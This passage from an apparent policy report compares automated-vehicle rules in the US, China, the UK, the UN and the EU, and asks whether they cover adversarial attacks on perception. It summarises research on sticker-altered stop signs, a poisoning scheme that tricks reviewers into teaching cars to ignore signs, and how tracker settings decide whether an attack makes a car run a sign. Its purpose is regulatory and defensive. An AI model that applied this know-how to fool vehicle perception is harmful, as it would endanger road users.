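The U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would create the first U.S. federal duty aimed at the ADS itself. To sell an automated vehicle, a manufacturer would need a safety case showing that the ADS presents no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. The case would have to describe the sensors and backups, the ODD, the hazard analyses and the manufacturer's own acceptance criteria. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn this duty into a safety standard.

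The manufacturer would certify that it had completed a safety case and give it to NHTSA on request, but no official would have to read it before the car went on sale. This is close to the "unreviewed self-attestation" that Consumer Reports warned about in its comments on GTR 26. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* observes that the resulting standard would be very different from any earlier standard, all of which set pass marks.

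The bill lists "competencies" that the safety case must address. The ADS must be able to recognise the limits of its ODD, obey traffic law, and detect and respond to pedestrians, cyclists, emergency vehicles and school buses likely to be present. These include much of what the "vision test" in Consumer Reports' poll covers, but the bill asks for an explanation instead of a test. The manufacturer explains how its car detects a cyclist, and the list sets no distance, lighting or success rate at which it must do so. In the text as introduced, the requirement to explain how the car meets the competencies mistakenly cites paragraph 5, which deals with a report to Congress, instead of paragraph 4.

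The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, according to Briceno's *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (2026). It would override state laws on automated vehicles, which could remove much of California's power over permits. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, lobbied for the bill and that unions opposed it.

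By mid-June the bill had not advanced much further. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the House Energy and Commerce Committee had passed a wider vehicle-safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, without any major provisions on automated vehicles. Congress was making more progress on rules for driverless lorries than for cars, because another bill, BUILD America 250, included a part on automated commercial vehicles that borrowed elements of the SELF DRIVE Act.

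### How well the car must drive

China and the UK both compare automated driving with a human driver, much as the UN does. The Chinese standard requires automated driving to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. The British Act requires principles that aim for a level of safety equal to, or higher than, that of "careful and competent" human drivers. In its draft statement of safety principles, published on 17 June 2026, the government chose a level "equal" to theirs.

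In 2022 the UK's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, described three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver. When the government of the day proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The Department for Transport now argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one would add to the UN requirements and delay deployment. It also points out that careful and competent drivers are already safer than average, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

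The department considered setting a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but decided against it. British fleets will be too small for some years to show whether a car meets such a target, and collision records arrive only after the authorisation decision. The first problem also affects the EU's 10⁻⁷ figure.

The draft therefore describes behaviour in ten principles, which include obeying traffic law and signs, responding to hazards early, adapting to the weather, driving predictably and keeping within the vehicle's limits. If a manufacturer uses data on human drivers, the data must represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Recordings of ordinary traffic, such as those used to build some published driver models, would need filtering first. The Dutch approval authority is considering a more concrete benchmark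 for lane-keeping systems, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The United States can't simply copy the phrase "careful and competent". In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for the ADS, which it expects to issue as one or more federal standards. By law, each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and be stated in objective terms, and its test procedure must let manufacturers make sure that their cars comply. A comparison with a human driver would meet these requirements only if NHTSA converted it into measurable results, much as Regulation 157 does with its cut-in formula.

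### Which tests the rules name

Of the three countries, China names the most tests. An inspection under its new standard combines a review of the manufacturer's safety management and safety file with tests to confirm that the vehicle performs as described. The guide to the Chinese standards lists three national standards for these tests: GB/T 41798 for the track, GB/T 44719 for public roads and GB/T 47025 for simulation. Outside laboratories do the testing. The manufacturer must also run its own simulation, field and road tests during development, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). MIIT says the standard covers all the core technical requirements of GTR 26 and adds the national detail needed to apply them, which matches what its delegate told the UN working party.

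The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's draft local specification, *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle*, shows what a Chinese track test involves. It has sections on recognising traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and the movements of nearby vehicles, and on emergency avoidance, stopping, takeover and driving with nobody on board. It also sets overall conditions for passing, and an annex describes tests at night and in unusual weather.

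The Chinese police may soon require a further test. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, would require every automated model to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules at a qualified institution before entering the market. A few days later, the authorities opened a consultation on a draft standard setting out the content and methods for such a test. The test would be separate from MIIT's safety standard, although both would presumably cover some of the same behaviour, such as stopping at red lights.

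The British plan resembles the human driving test. The agency that examines learner drivers has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt its marking framework for automated vehicles. They will first use it to assess companies that want to run commercial pilots, and the department expects it to help with authorisation later. Evidence can also come from simulation and test tracks, but the principles don't set a fixed list of scenarios.

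This analogy needs care because the human driving test implicitly relies on people's shared ability to recognise a sign despite small changes. A learner who stops at three clean stop signs will almost certainly stop at one with a sticker on it, so the examiner needn't check. An ADS could drive for 40 minutes as smoothly as an excellent learner and still misread the next altered sign.

The United States specifies no test for the ADS and relies heavily on oversight after sale. A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve an ADS or a Level 2 system. In 2025, NHTSA narrowed the order to exclude types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up. Between June and the end of that year, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, its inquiries under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations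 and prompted seven recalls.

The recalls show that the order has practical effects, but the counts are a poor measure of safety without the miles driven. They also exclude attacks that nobody has carried out yet.

### What the rules cover when somebody attacks

In the United States, federal regulators address vulnerability to attack mainly through the law on safety defects. NHTSA can seek a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect, even if it meets every standard. One precedent for security flaws is Fiat Chrysler's 2015 recall of about 1.4 million vehicles, after two researchers showed that they could control a Jeep through its internet connection. No federal standard required the car to resist such an attack. A recall would be harder to justify for a vehicle that misreads an altered road sign, because the manufacturer could argue that the defect was in the sign.

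The SELF DRIVE Act would require a cybersecurity plan covering "cyber attacks, unauthorized intrusions, and false vehicle control commands". This wording is very close to what California has required manufacturers to certify since 2018. A forged radio message instructing the car to brake is a false control command. A sticker on a sign sends no command and gives no one access to the car's computer, so the plan would cover it only if "cyber attack" were read broadly enough to include it. The bill lists the plan among the competencies of the ADS, although a plan describes the manufacturer's procedures rather than what the car can do.

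China has a mandatory cybersecurity standard for vehicles, GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new applications for type approval since 1 July 2026. It requires a cybersecurity management system and includes technical tests of external connections, communications, software updates and data, which are all routes into the vehicle's electronics. The Beijing track specification has a similar emphasis, as its one named security test is for messages between the car and its surroundings.

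Newer Chinese documents may address attacks that deceive a car's perception. On 10 November 2026 China's automotive standards committee published six drafts on AI in vehicles, open for comment until 10 December. One covers the information security of automotive AI, and another covers testing end-to-end systems. The security draft would be a sensible place to address adversarial examples. However, all six would be guiding documents, which are not mandatory.

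The draft Chinese traffic law would also make the manufacturer or importer liable if an automated car broke a traffic rule with its ADS active, unless the company could prove that the violation had nothing to do with the automated driving function. That would be hard to prove if the car ran a stop sign because it misread an altered sign. The manufacturer would therefore have a financial reason to look for such weaknesses, even without a required attack test. The incentive would be modest if the penalty were an ordinary traffic fine, but a crash could bring much larger claims.

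Shanghai's rules for test vehicles, published in November 2026, require the operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. The rule does not distinguish between a broken sensor and a person who refuses to move out of the way. Neither the UN texts nor the British principles give the operator such a measurable duty.

The UK has chosen to leave cybersecurity out of its safety principles. The Department for Transport argues that other parts of the framework deal with it better, and refers to the cybersecurity section of its December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence disagreed. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department's summary of the 80 responses, records complaints that the approach didn't integrate cybersecurity sufficiently and treated security as a final check instead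 of part of the design from the start.

Assessing driving and security separately makes sense for encryption and software updates, which a driving examiner can't judge. It works less well for altered signs, which don't fit neatly into either subject. A car that fails to stop at a stop sign with a sticker on it has broken the first British principle, on obeying signs, and probably the third, on responding to hazards. But driving officials and security officials may each leave altered signs to the other.

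### The case for each design

The argument for the American design is that the technology changes faster than an approval authority can work. NHTSA found from its own exemptions that conditions fixed for a vehicle's whole life were often impractical, because a system that starts as a small, slow service may soon be able to do much more. A company that needn't wait for approval can also gather evidence sooner. The British government's best evidence that automated cars can be safer than human drivers comes from Waymo's fleet, which drove 56.7 million miles under American rules without a human at the wheel. Waymo's own peer-reviewed comparison found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers.

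The findings are good evidence for Waymo's cars, but they don't show that the American rules would have kept a worse company's cars off the road. The department warns that they are specific to one operator. The flexible system does have an advantage once an attack becomes known, because a manufacturer can change its software without waiting for a new approval.

China's design makes vehicles easier to compare. If every model takes the same track tests at an outside laboratory, officials can see which ones failed, and small manufacturers know what they have to achieve. Zhitongcaijing (2026), a Chinese financial news service, describes the aim as a "unified safety entry baseline". However, manufacturers can tune their cars to the published scenarios, a common weakness of pass-fail tests. The review of the safety file is meant to catch some of this, but the quality of the review depends on the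 reviewers, as under the UN rules.

The British system makes a minister answerable for the decision, and members of Parliament can ask the minister why if a dangerous car is authorised. The minister announced in Lightwood's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the statement of principles is due to go before Parliament for approval in 2027. The Secretary of State must then publish a yearly report on how the authorised vehicles have performed, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents.

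This kind of accountability works only if the minister's officials can examine the evidence themselves. Some respondents complained that the plan relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases and compared it unfavourably with the licensing of drivers and medicines. Industry respondents wanted no new checks beyond those in the UN regulation. The principles are also so general that two officials could apply them to the same car and disagree, which makes it harder to defend a refusal or criticise an approval.

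### Adding an attack test

The quickest way to require robustness to attack in the United States is through NHTSA's exemptions. The agency may attach any terms it considers appropriate to an exemption, so without a new law it could require a manufacturer to show how its car responds to altered signs before the first vehicle carries passengers. But the condition would cover only vehicles that need an exemption, so it would not apply to a car that runs the same software but has a steering wheel.

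A federal standard would cover both, but its test would have to be objective. If NHTSA printed one sticker design in the standard, manufacturers could train their software on that design and leave it vulnerable to others. If the agency kept the design secret, manufacturers couldn't make sure in advance that their cars complied. NHTSA could instead publish the whole class of designs and the method for generating them, require the car to stop for every one, and let the laboratory choose a few at random. Manufacturers could test as many designs as they liked beforehand, but they might still argue in court that a test with a random element isn't objective.

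If the SELF DRIVE Act passed, NHTSA could also issue standards that modify or interpret the competencies. It could interpret "detect and respond to any object" to include objects that somebody has altered. The safety case would then have to cover attacks, but the manufacturer would still judge for itself whether it had addressed them adequately, unless NHTSA added a test.

China would need the fewest legal changes. Its inspections already use outside laboratories and national test methods, so the standards committee could add an altered sign to the track tests, or to the traffic-rules test while that is still a draft. The harder, technical work would be defining which alterations count, how many runs each car gets and how many failures it may have. The committee would also have to revise the designs regularly, because manufacturers would train their systems against any fixed set in a national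 standard.

In the UK, the Secretary of State could ask for evidence on altered signs under the draft principles, because a careful and competent driver stops at them. To make this routine, the government would have to assign the subject to either the driving assessment or the cybersecurity rules, and tell manufacturers what evidence it expects. In its consultation, which closed on 9 September 2026 according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the department asked whether any excluded subject should go back into the principles. It has also promised a separate consultation on the details of authorisation, where a test procedure would fit more easily than in a list of ten general principles.

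## UN Regulation 155 and the EU AI Act: what security law requires

Most rules on automated driving leave cyber-attacks to a separate law, UN Regulation 155, so whether anyone examines a car's response to an altered road sign depends largely on what that regulation covers. The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions this type of attack, but most of the Act doesn't apply to vehicles.

### How an authority approves a vehicle's security

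UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers almost any road vehicle with at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs a function such as braking. It therefore applies to ordinary cars as well as those with an ADS.

The authority first assesses the manufacturer's cyber security management system, meaning its procedures for finding and treating risks, testing its vehicles and responding to attacks. These procedures must cover the whole life of a vehicle type, until the last vehicle of that type has left the road. If they are satisfactory, the authority issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

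The manufacturer can then apply for approval of a vehicle type. Under paragraph 7.3, it must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, including the vehicle's interactions with external systems. It must also protect the vehicle against the risks it finds. Annex 5 lists threats and corresponding mitigations. The manufacturer must consider every listed threat "as well as any other relevant risk". It must apply the listed mitigations where they are relevant, and find others where they are not sufficient.

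The authority checks the documents and, under paragraph 5.1.2, tests a vehicle, but only to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. It tests only a sample of these measures, focusing on high risks, and may do so together with the manufacturer.

If a manufacturer documents that its car compares every road sign with a stored map, the authority could put up a sign that is missing from the map and confirm that the car detects the mismatch. This test would show that the car makes the comparison, but not how it would respond to an altered sign on a road where the map is out of date. Evidence that a measure works comes mainly from the manufacturer's own tests, although paragraph 5.1.3 requires the authority to refuse approval if those tests were not "appropriate and sufficient".

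UN Regulation 155 contains no pass/fail criteria. In May 2022 the Chinese expert told the UN working party that this made it difficult to write a national standard based on the regulation, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). The mandatory standard that China later adopted includes technical tests.

However, authorities do set their own minimums. Paragraph 5.3.3 requires each authority to describe its assessment methods in a secure database called DETA at least 14 days before it first uses them to grant an approval. The description must let other authorities understand "what minimum performance levels" it adopted for each requirement and how it checks them. The other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If the authority can't take their comments into account, the UN working party must agree on a common interpretation, which every authority must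 then follow.

Authorities could use this procedure to introduce an attack test without amending the regulation. One authority could decide that a car must stop at 49 out of 50 altered stop signs and upload that figure as its minimum. If other authorities objected, the working party would have to settle the matter for all of them. But the authority would first have to accept that altered signs fall under the regulation. The database is also secret, so outside researchers can't see whether any authority has set such a level or whether it is sensible. Even China had no access in 2022, so it couldn't take part in the peer review.

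### The four kinds of attack and Annex 5

| Attack | Closest threat in Annex 5 | Mitigation listed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion over the internet | Unauthorised access to servers, malicious software | Security and access controls |
| Forged satellite signal or message from another car | Spoofing of messages by impersonation | Checking that messages are authentic and intact |
| False radar or lidar signal | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
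| Altered road sign | None | None |
| Person blocking the car | None | None |

Annex 5 covers intrusion most thoroughly. It includes insiders who abuse their privileges, stolen cryptographic keys, infected USB sticks, and software corrupted before an otherwise secure update. Corrupted training data fits this list less well, because an attacker may not need to break in to corrupt it.

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a joint report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Joint Research Centre, describes a hypothetical attack. Attackers put up objects that resemble stop signs but that any person would recognise as something else. Cars stop and report an anomaly, and the manufacturer's reviewers label the object as one to ignore. After the next update, the attackers make real stop signs look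 like that object so that cars will ignore them. Access controls would not prevent this, because the attackers never gain unauthorised access.

The listed mitigation is a good one for forged messages, because a satellite signal or a message from another car can carry a cryptographic signature, and the receiver can reject it if the signature is wrong. A lidar pulse reflected from a wall normally carries no signature. Security controls for "systems that have remote access" also suit a wireless key much better than a lidar. The threat itself is unclearly worded, since "short range wireless systems or sensors" might mean only wireless sensors, such as those that report tyre pressure. Annex 5 has a more useful mitigation for a different threat, the falsifying of a vehicle's records, which is to compare data from different sources. The manufacturer may use this for lidar, and must find something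 suitable if the listed mitigation isn't enough.

The regulation doesn't, on any reasonable reading, cover a person who stands in front of a driverless car, because the person doesn't threaten any component or feed the car false information. Only the general duties in the driving rules apply.

### Whether an altered sign is a cyber threat

Annex 5 does not mention altered road signs, so whether the regulation covers them depends on its general terms. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A sticker on a stop sign does not damage a component or break into a computer. The camera records the sign accurately, and the software processes the image as designed. The entries in Annex 5 all concern the vehicle's own hardware, software and data, the servers and devices connected to it, or the people who handle them. A manufacturer could fairly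 conclude that the drafters meant to address hacking and did not have vandalized signs in mind.

Other parts of the text support the opposite conclusion. The definition also covers the vehicle's "functions", which include recognising signs if the car drives itself. A vulnerability is defined as any weakness of an asset that a threat can exploit, with no requirement that the attacker gain access. Software that misreads a stop sign because of a sticker has such a weakness.

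One of Annex 5's examples of manipulated sensor data is a magnet used to disturb a sensor on the gearbox. The sensor detects magnetic fields, so the magnet can falsify the reading without any change to the electronics, much as a sticker on a stop sign changes the camera's image. But the magnet has to be on or near the vehicle, and the listed mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. A manufacturer can restrict access to a gearbox by sealing it, but it can't restrict access to every stop sign the vehicle might pass.

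The broader reading is more convincing, mainly because manufacturers must consider "any other relevant risk". Researchers have published experiments with altered signs for years, so the risk is plainly relevant to a car that relies on cameras to obey signs. A footnote on the skills that authorities need also gives some support. It mentions ISO/PAS 21448, which deals with systems that cause danger while working as designed, alongside the two standards for functional safety and cybersecurity.

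In practice, the narrow reading is easier for both authorities and manufacturers. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has ignored a threat listed in Annex 5, but if the threat is unlisted, the authority has to argue that the risk was relevant. A manufacturer that includes altered signs in its assessment must protect the car against them, and the authority may then test that protection, so a manufacturer may avoid both by leaving them out. It could also present its Regulation 155 approval as proof of security under Regulation 157, even though nobody had assessed the threat from altered signs.

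### Rating how feasible an attack is

Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess risks but doesn't prescribe a method. Many use ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's vehicle cybersecurity standard. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the standard can also support the regulation's requirements on suppliers.

Under the standard, engineers describe a threat, rate the harm it could do, and work out the steps an attacker would have to take. They then rate the feasibility of those steps as high, medium, low or very low. One accepted method is to add up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity to reach the target, and equipment that the attack requires. A higher total means the attack is harder, so its feasibility is rated lower.

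Suppose a company treats a total of up to 13 points as high feasibility and 14 to 19 as medium. It rates an attack with a sticker on a stop sign before and after somebody publishes a design that works:

| What the attacker needs | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A month (4) | A day (0) |
| Expertise | An expert (6) | None (0) |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted (3) | Public (0) |
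| Access to a sign | Easy (1) | Easy (1) |
| Equipment | Specialised (4) | Ordinary (0) |
| Total | 18, medium | 1, high |

The car is the same in both columns, so a rating made during development can be badly wrong a year later. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to have procedures for keeping its risk assessment current. The initial rating also depends on judgement. Another engineer might think a proficient amateur (3 points) with an ordinary printer (0) could design the sticker. The total before publication would then be 11, and the attack's feasibility would be rated high from the start.

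The engineers combine feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. This is a sensible way to prioritize threats but a poor substitute for a test, because the feasibility rating estimates the attacker's effort, not how often attacks succeed. A more robust car should take longer to fool, which would lower the feasibility rating, but the engineers can't know how much longer without attacking the car.

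A regulator could still use the ratings to decide which attacks a threat model includes. It might, for example, require an ADS to drive safely under every attack that one person with public information and ordinary equipment could prepare in a week. The regulator would have to set the points itself, because a manufacturer could otherwise exclude attacks that are hard to defend against by rating them as infeasible.

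### What the AI Act says about adversarial examples

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The text, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, calls for measures against corrupted training data and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples. An altered stop sign fits this description. So does the attack in which reviewers unknowingly teach cars to ignore a sign, because the Act covers attacks that don't involve unauthorised access.

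Article 15 is much less clear about how well a system must resist attack. The level has to be "appropriate", and the measures are required "where appropriate". The European Commission's online summary, *Article 15*, states that providers must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. They have no matching duty to declare an attack success rate. Under the text reproduced online in EU AI Act's *Article 15*, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring accuracy and robustness, which leaves the numbers to later work. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues, 2024) compares these provisions with research on machine learning and finds both legal problems and shortcomings.

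Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to vehicles. The Act's requirements apply alongside existing EU product law for products such as toys and medical devices. But only a few of its articles apply to vehicles, aircraft and some other products, and legislators left the requirements for these to the laws for each sector. Vehicles already had a detailed approval system, so a second assessment under the AI Act would have duplicated much of the work.

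The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, kept this exemption for vehicles, so car manufacturers still have no duty under Article 15 to protect their sign recognition against stickers. The amendment also delayed Article 15 until 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that the article covers directly.

### How the requirements could enter vehicle law

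Some of the articles that do apply to vehicles amend the EU's two main laws on vehicle approval. When the Commission uses these laws to adopt detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, is one such set of rules. The duty has applied since 27 July 2026, four months after the Commission's amendment on valet parking took effect. The next amendment that deals with AI in driverless cars should therefore be the first for which the Commission must consider adversarial examples.

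It is uncertain how much the Commission must then do. According to the recitals, or explanatory introduction, to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), vehicle law and similar laws are expected to "incorporate" corresponding requirements "in due course". *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025) likewise states that the detailed rules must incorporate them. But a duty to take requirements into account is weaker than a duty to copy them. The Commission could consider adversarial examples and conclude that Regulation 155 already covers them. Whether that conclusion was correct would depend on the disputed definition of cyber security.

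The duty is also limited to AI systems that count as safety components. Fernández Llorca and colleagues pointed out that EU laws on machinery and lifts use this term for parts the product could run without, such as an emergency stop, whereas almost everything relevant to safety in a driverless car is also needed for driving. They called for a clear definition of the term for vehicles.

The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act partly clarifies what counts as a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Functions that serve only convenience do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Sign recognition in a driverless car qualifies because a misread stop sign can kill someone, and an end-to-end model qualifies for the same reason.

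Under the amendment, member states may now allow manufacturers to test AI-equipped vehicles in real conditions, following a plan agreed with the authority, to check whether they meet the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15. Participation is optional for the state and the manufacturer, but an authority could learn from these trials how to measure robustness before any rule requires it. The amendment also requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. A standard that defined a set of altered signs and a way to count failures would be more useful to a vehicle authority than Article 15 itself.

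If the Commission copied Article 15 into vehicle law, manufacturers could no longer argue that they were not responsible for altered signs. Assessors would still have no pass mark, so they would have to decide for each car what level of resistance was "appropriate".

### Expert advice since 2021

Dede and colleagues saw the need for such tests early, when attacks on the AI in vehicles existed only in theory and in controlled experiments. They expected this to change quickly as automation spread. They mainly recommended that manufacturers check the security and robustness of AI models and data throughout a system's life, instead of once during development. They also wanted plans for handling incidents, security policies that covered suppliers and ready-made third-party AI models, and teams that combined automotive, machine-learning and security specialists.

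The report also rated several attack scenarios. For altered signs and road markings, it rated the impact medium to high but the potential to spread low, because only cars that pass the altered sign are affected. Malicious software sent from the manufacturer's servers rated high on both. The low rating for spread is reasonable for a single sign, but too low for a design that many people can copy. The suggested countermeasures include checking each sign against a digital map and using several sensors, and an authority could test both.

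In May 2023, the UN group responsible for Regulation 155 proposed new terms of reference that did not explicitly mention AI, because it had identified no work specific to AI (GlobalAutoRegs, *CS/OTA*, 2023).

Fernández Llorca and colleagues returned to the question in a workshop of 21 academics, then studied it more closely in a smaller group. They found gaps in ordinary testing that also matter for attacks. Test tracks use standard dummies, and a manufacturer can tune a system to recognise these without making it better at recognising pedestrians in different clothes. Good track results can't be assumed to carry over to real traffic unless the dummies and scenarios have been shown to represent it. The team also distinguished accuracy under normal conditions from accuracy when an attacker is trying to reduce it.

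The study graded attacks by how close they had come to real traffic. At the first level, researchers have fooled the type of algorithm used in cars, but on an unrelated task. At the second, they have fooled it on a driving task such as reading signs. The third level requires a demonstration in a vehicle or on a similar test platform, and the fourth requires a case on the road. Of the five deliberate attacks in the study's table of examples, four were at the second level and one, on traffic signs, was at the third. The table also lists real incidents, but the team believed these were probably accidents.

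This is a fair reason for regulators not to treat every laboratory result as an urgent danger. It is a weaker reason to wait, because the table was only a selection and, as the team noted, an attack can appear on the road without passing through the earlier levels.

The study reported that many AI engineers see adversarial examples more as a performance problem than a security problem. If so, the uncertainty over Regulation 155 exists inside companies too. Defences are difficult to add later, since many published ones stop only the attacks they were designed for. The team therefore proposed security audits for AI components, with defences built in during development.

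### The UN proposals of 2026

The UK has found a gap in Regulation 155 even for ordinary hacking. The regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a robotaxi operator is a customer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), the UK pointed out in April 2026 that the new ADS rules allow operators to switch off the ADS remotely. An intruder in an operator's computers could therefore send unauthorised commands to its cars. Checking that messages are authentic might not help, because the commands would come from a genuine workstation.

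The UK proposed that manufacturers should identify the risks that operators pose and tell operators which minimum security controls their workstations need. It drafted changes to the threats and mitigations in Annex 5 for this purpose, GlobalAutoRegs reports. At the end of June the UN security group decided that the proposal needed further development. In September the group didn't discuss the proposal but invited members to consider a "general refresh of Annex 5", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

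A general revision would be an obvious opportunity to add altered signs and other deceptive objects to the list. Authorities would then have to refuse approval to a manufacturer that had ignored them, and the argument over the definition would lose most of its practical importance. A supplement has already improved the list's explanations and examples of spoofing threats. It took effect in January 2024, after all 35 parties present had voted for it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The next supplement, due for a vote in March 2027, deals with vehicles built in several stages and with which authority issues the certificates.

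The drafters would also have to name a mitigation, and none of the existing ones applies to road signs. They could require vehicles to compare signs with a map, which is specific enough to test but fails at temporary roadworks. A general requirement to make the software robust would cover everything, but an assessor could not check it unless another document defined the test.

A separate 2026 proposal would change the draft guidance on which security problems a manufacturer must report under the new ADS rules. The draft referred to cases in which an attacker had compromised a safety-relevant control unit. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal would replace this with any identified cybersecurity threat to such a unit. It would also delete a reference to manipulation of the channel that controls the ADS, and align reporting with Regulation 155 where that regulation applies. The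 guidance was still on the agenda of the group's October session.

Reporting threats before anyone has exploited them would give authorities an earlier warning. The alignment could delay that warning, because Regulation 155 requires a report only once a year, "or more frequently if relevant". The new wording also still refers to control units. If a manufacturer learned that a certain sticker made its cars fail to stop at stop signs, it could argue that the sticker threatened no control unit and that it had nothing to report until a car crashed.

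## Altered traffic signs: from laboratory models to cars on sale

The dispute over Regulation 155 matters in practice because altered signs can fool some cars on sale, not just laboratory models. Researchers' attempts to hide a real sign from such cars have mostly failed, but a later attempt to make two of them read a sign that wasn't there nearly always succeeded. The difference is partly due to what a car's software does with a sign after reading it, which also affects how a regulator could measure robustness.

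### The sticker experiment of 2017

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built two classifiers, programs that identify the type of sign in a picture cropped to a single sign. The one trained on American signs got 91% of its test pictures right, and the one trained mostly on German signs got 95.7%. The team then put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers looked like graffiti or abstract art to a passer-by, but the team had designed them to make a classifier classify the sign as a speed limit sign.

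The researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to one side. Abstract-art stickers, designed separately for each classifier, produced the intended wrong answer in every picture with the American classifier and in 80% with the other. A graffiti design worked in two thirds of the pictures. The team then drove towards the sign from about 76 metres away at up to 32 km/h, filming it with a phone, and checked every tenth frame. The abstract-art stickers worked in 84.8% of these frames with the American classifier and 87.5% with the other.

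The researchers counted a picture only if the classifier had correctly read an unaltered sign from the same position, so the rates exclude ordinary mistakes. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers knew how the classifiers worked internally, they cropped every picture by hand, and no car used the results.

A car must first use a detector to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported the result in its title, but researchers fooled detectors with altered signs the following year. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car in real driving, but a test of one car doesn't show how many others share the weakness.

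### Why a misread frame may not change the driving

Between the detector and the brakes, a tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame, a planner decides what the car should do, and a controller operates the pedals. An error by the detector may therefore have no effect on the pedals. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks against the AI in driving systems and defences against those attacks. Only about a quarter of this work tested the whole system. For camera-based object detection, the most studied part, the share was 7.4%.

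To see whether this mattered, Shen's team ran three published stop-sign attacks in a simulator, at five speeds from 16 to 48 km/h and in nine combinations of weather and light. One attack fooled the detector in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres of the sign, yet the car overran the stop line only at 16 km/h. The other two attacks never caused an overrun. The tracker had picked up the sign from further away and kept tracking it while the detector failed. At 16 km/h, the car spent so many frames near the sign that the tracker dropped it.

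In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) based their simulation on video of real printed signs. They measured how often detectors found each sign at each distance, then made the detector in a simulated car fail at the same rates. At 40 to 56 km/h, none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run the stop sign, although the strongest succeeded in 71.2% of frames.

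That 71.2% overstates the attack's effect because it is an average over nine bands of distance out to 45 metres, and in the five furthest bands the detector didn't find a clean sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. Eykholt's way of counting would have excluded most of the misses that the attack didn't cause.

However, tracking doesn't protect a car from every attack. Wang's team redesigned the same attack for the distances at which the car has to decide to brake. This raised the success rate only from 71.2% to 87.8% of frames, but at 40 km/h the car went from stopping in all ten runs to stopping in none.

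### One failure rate, different outcomes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h with a camera that takes 20 frames a second. To stop gently, at 3.4 m/s², it must start braking 28 metres before the line. The camera takes 50 frames between the moment the sign comes into view and that braking point, and the detector misses the sign in 30 of them, or 60%. The tracker accepts a sign after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. (These are the settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and Wang's team used them in some of its tests.)

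If the detector misses the first 30 frames and finds the sign in the other 20, the tracker accepts the sign at the 34th frame. The car is then still 11 metres short of the braking point, so it stops normally. Four good frames were enough to establish the sign. The same number of failures in a different order can have a different result:

| Order of the 50 frames | Car that drops a sign after six misses | Car that keeps a sign until it has passed it |
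|---|---|---|
| 30 misses, then 20 detections | Stops | Stops |
| 20 detections, then 30 misses | Runs the sign | Stops |
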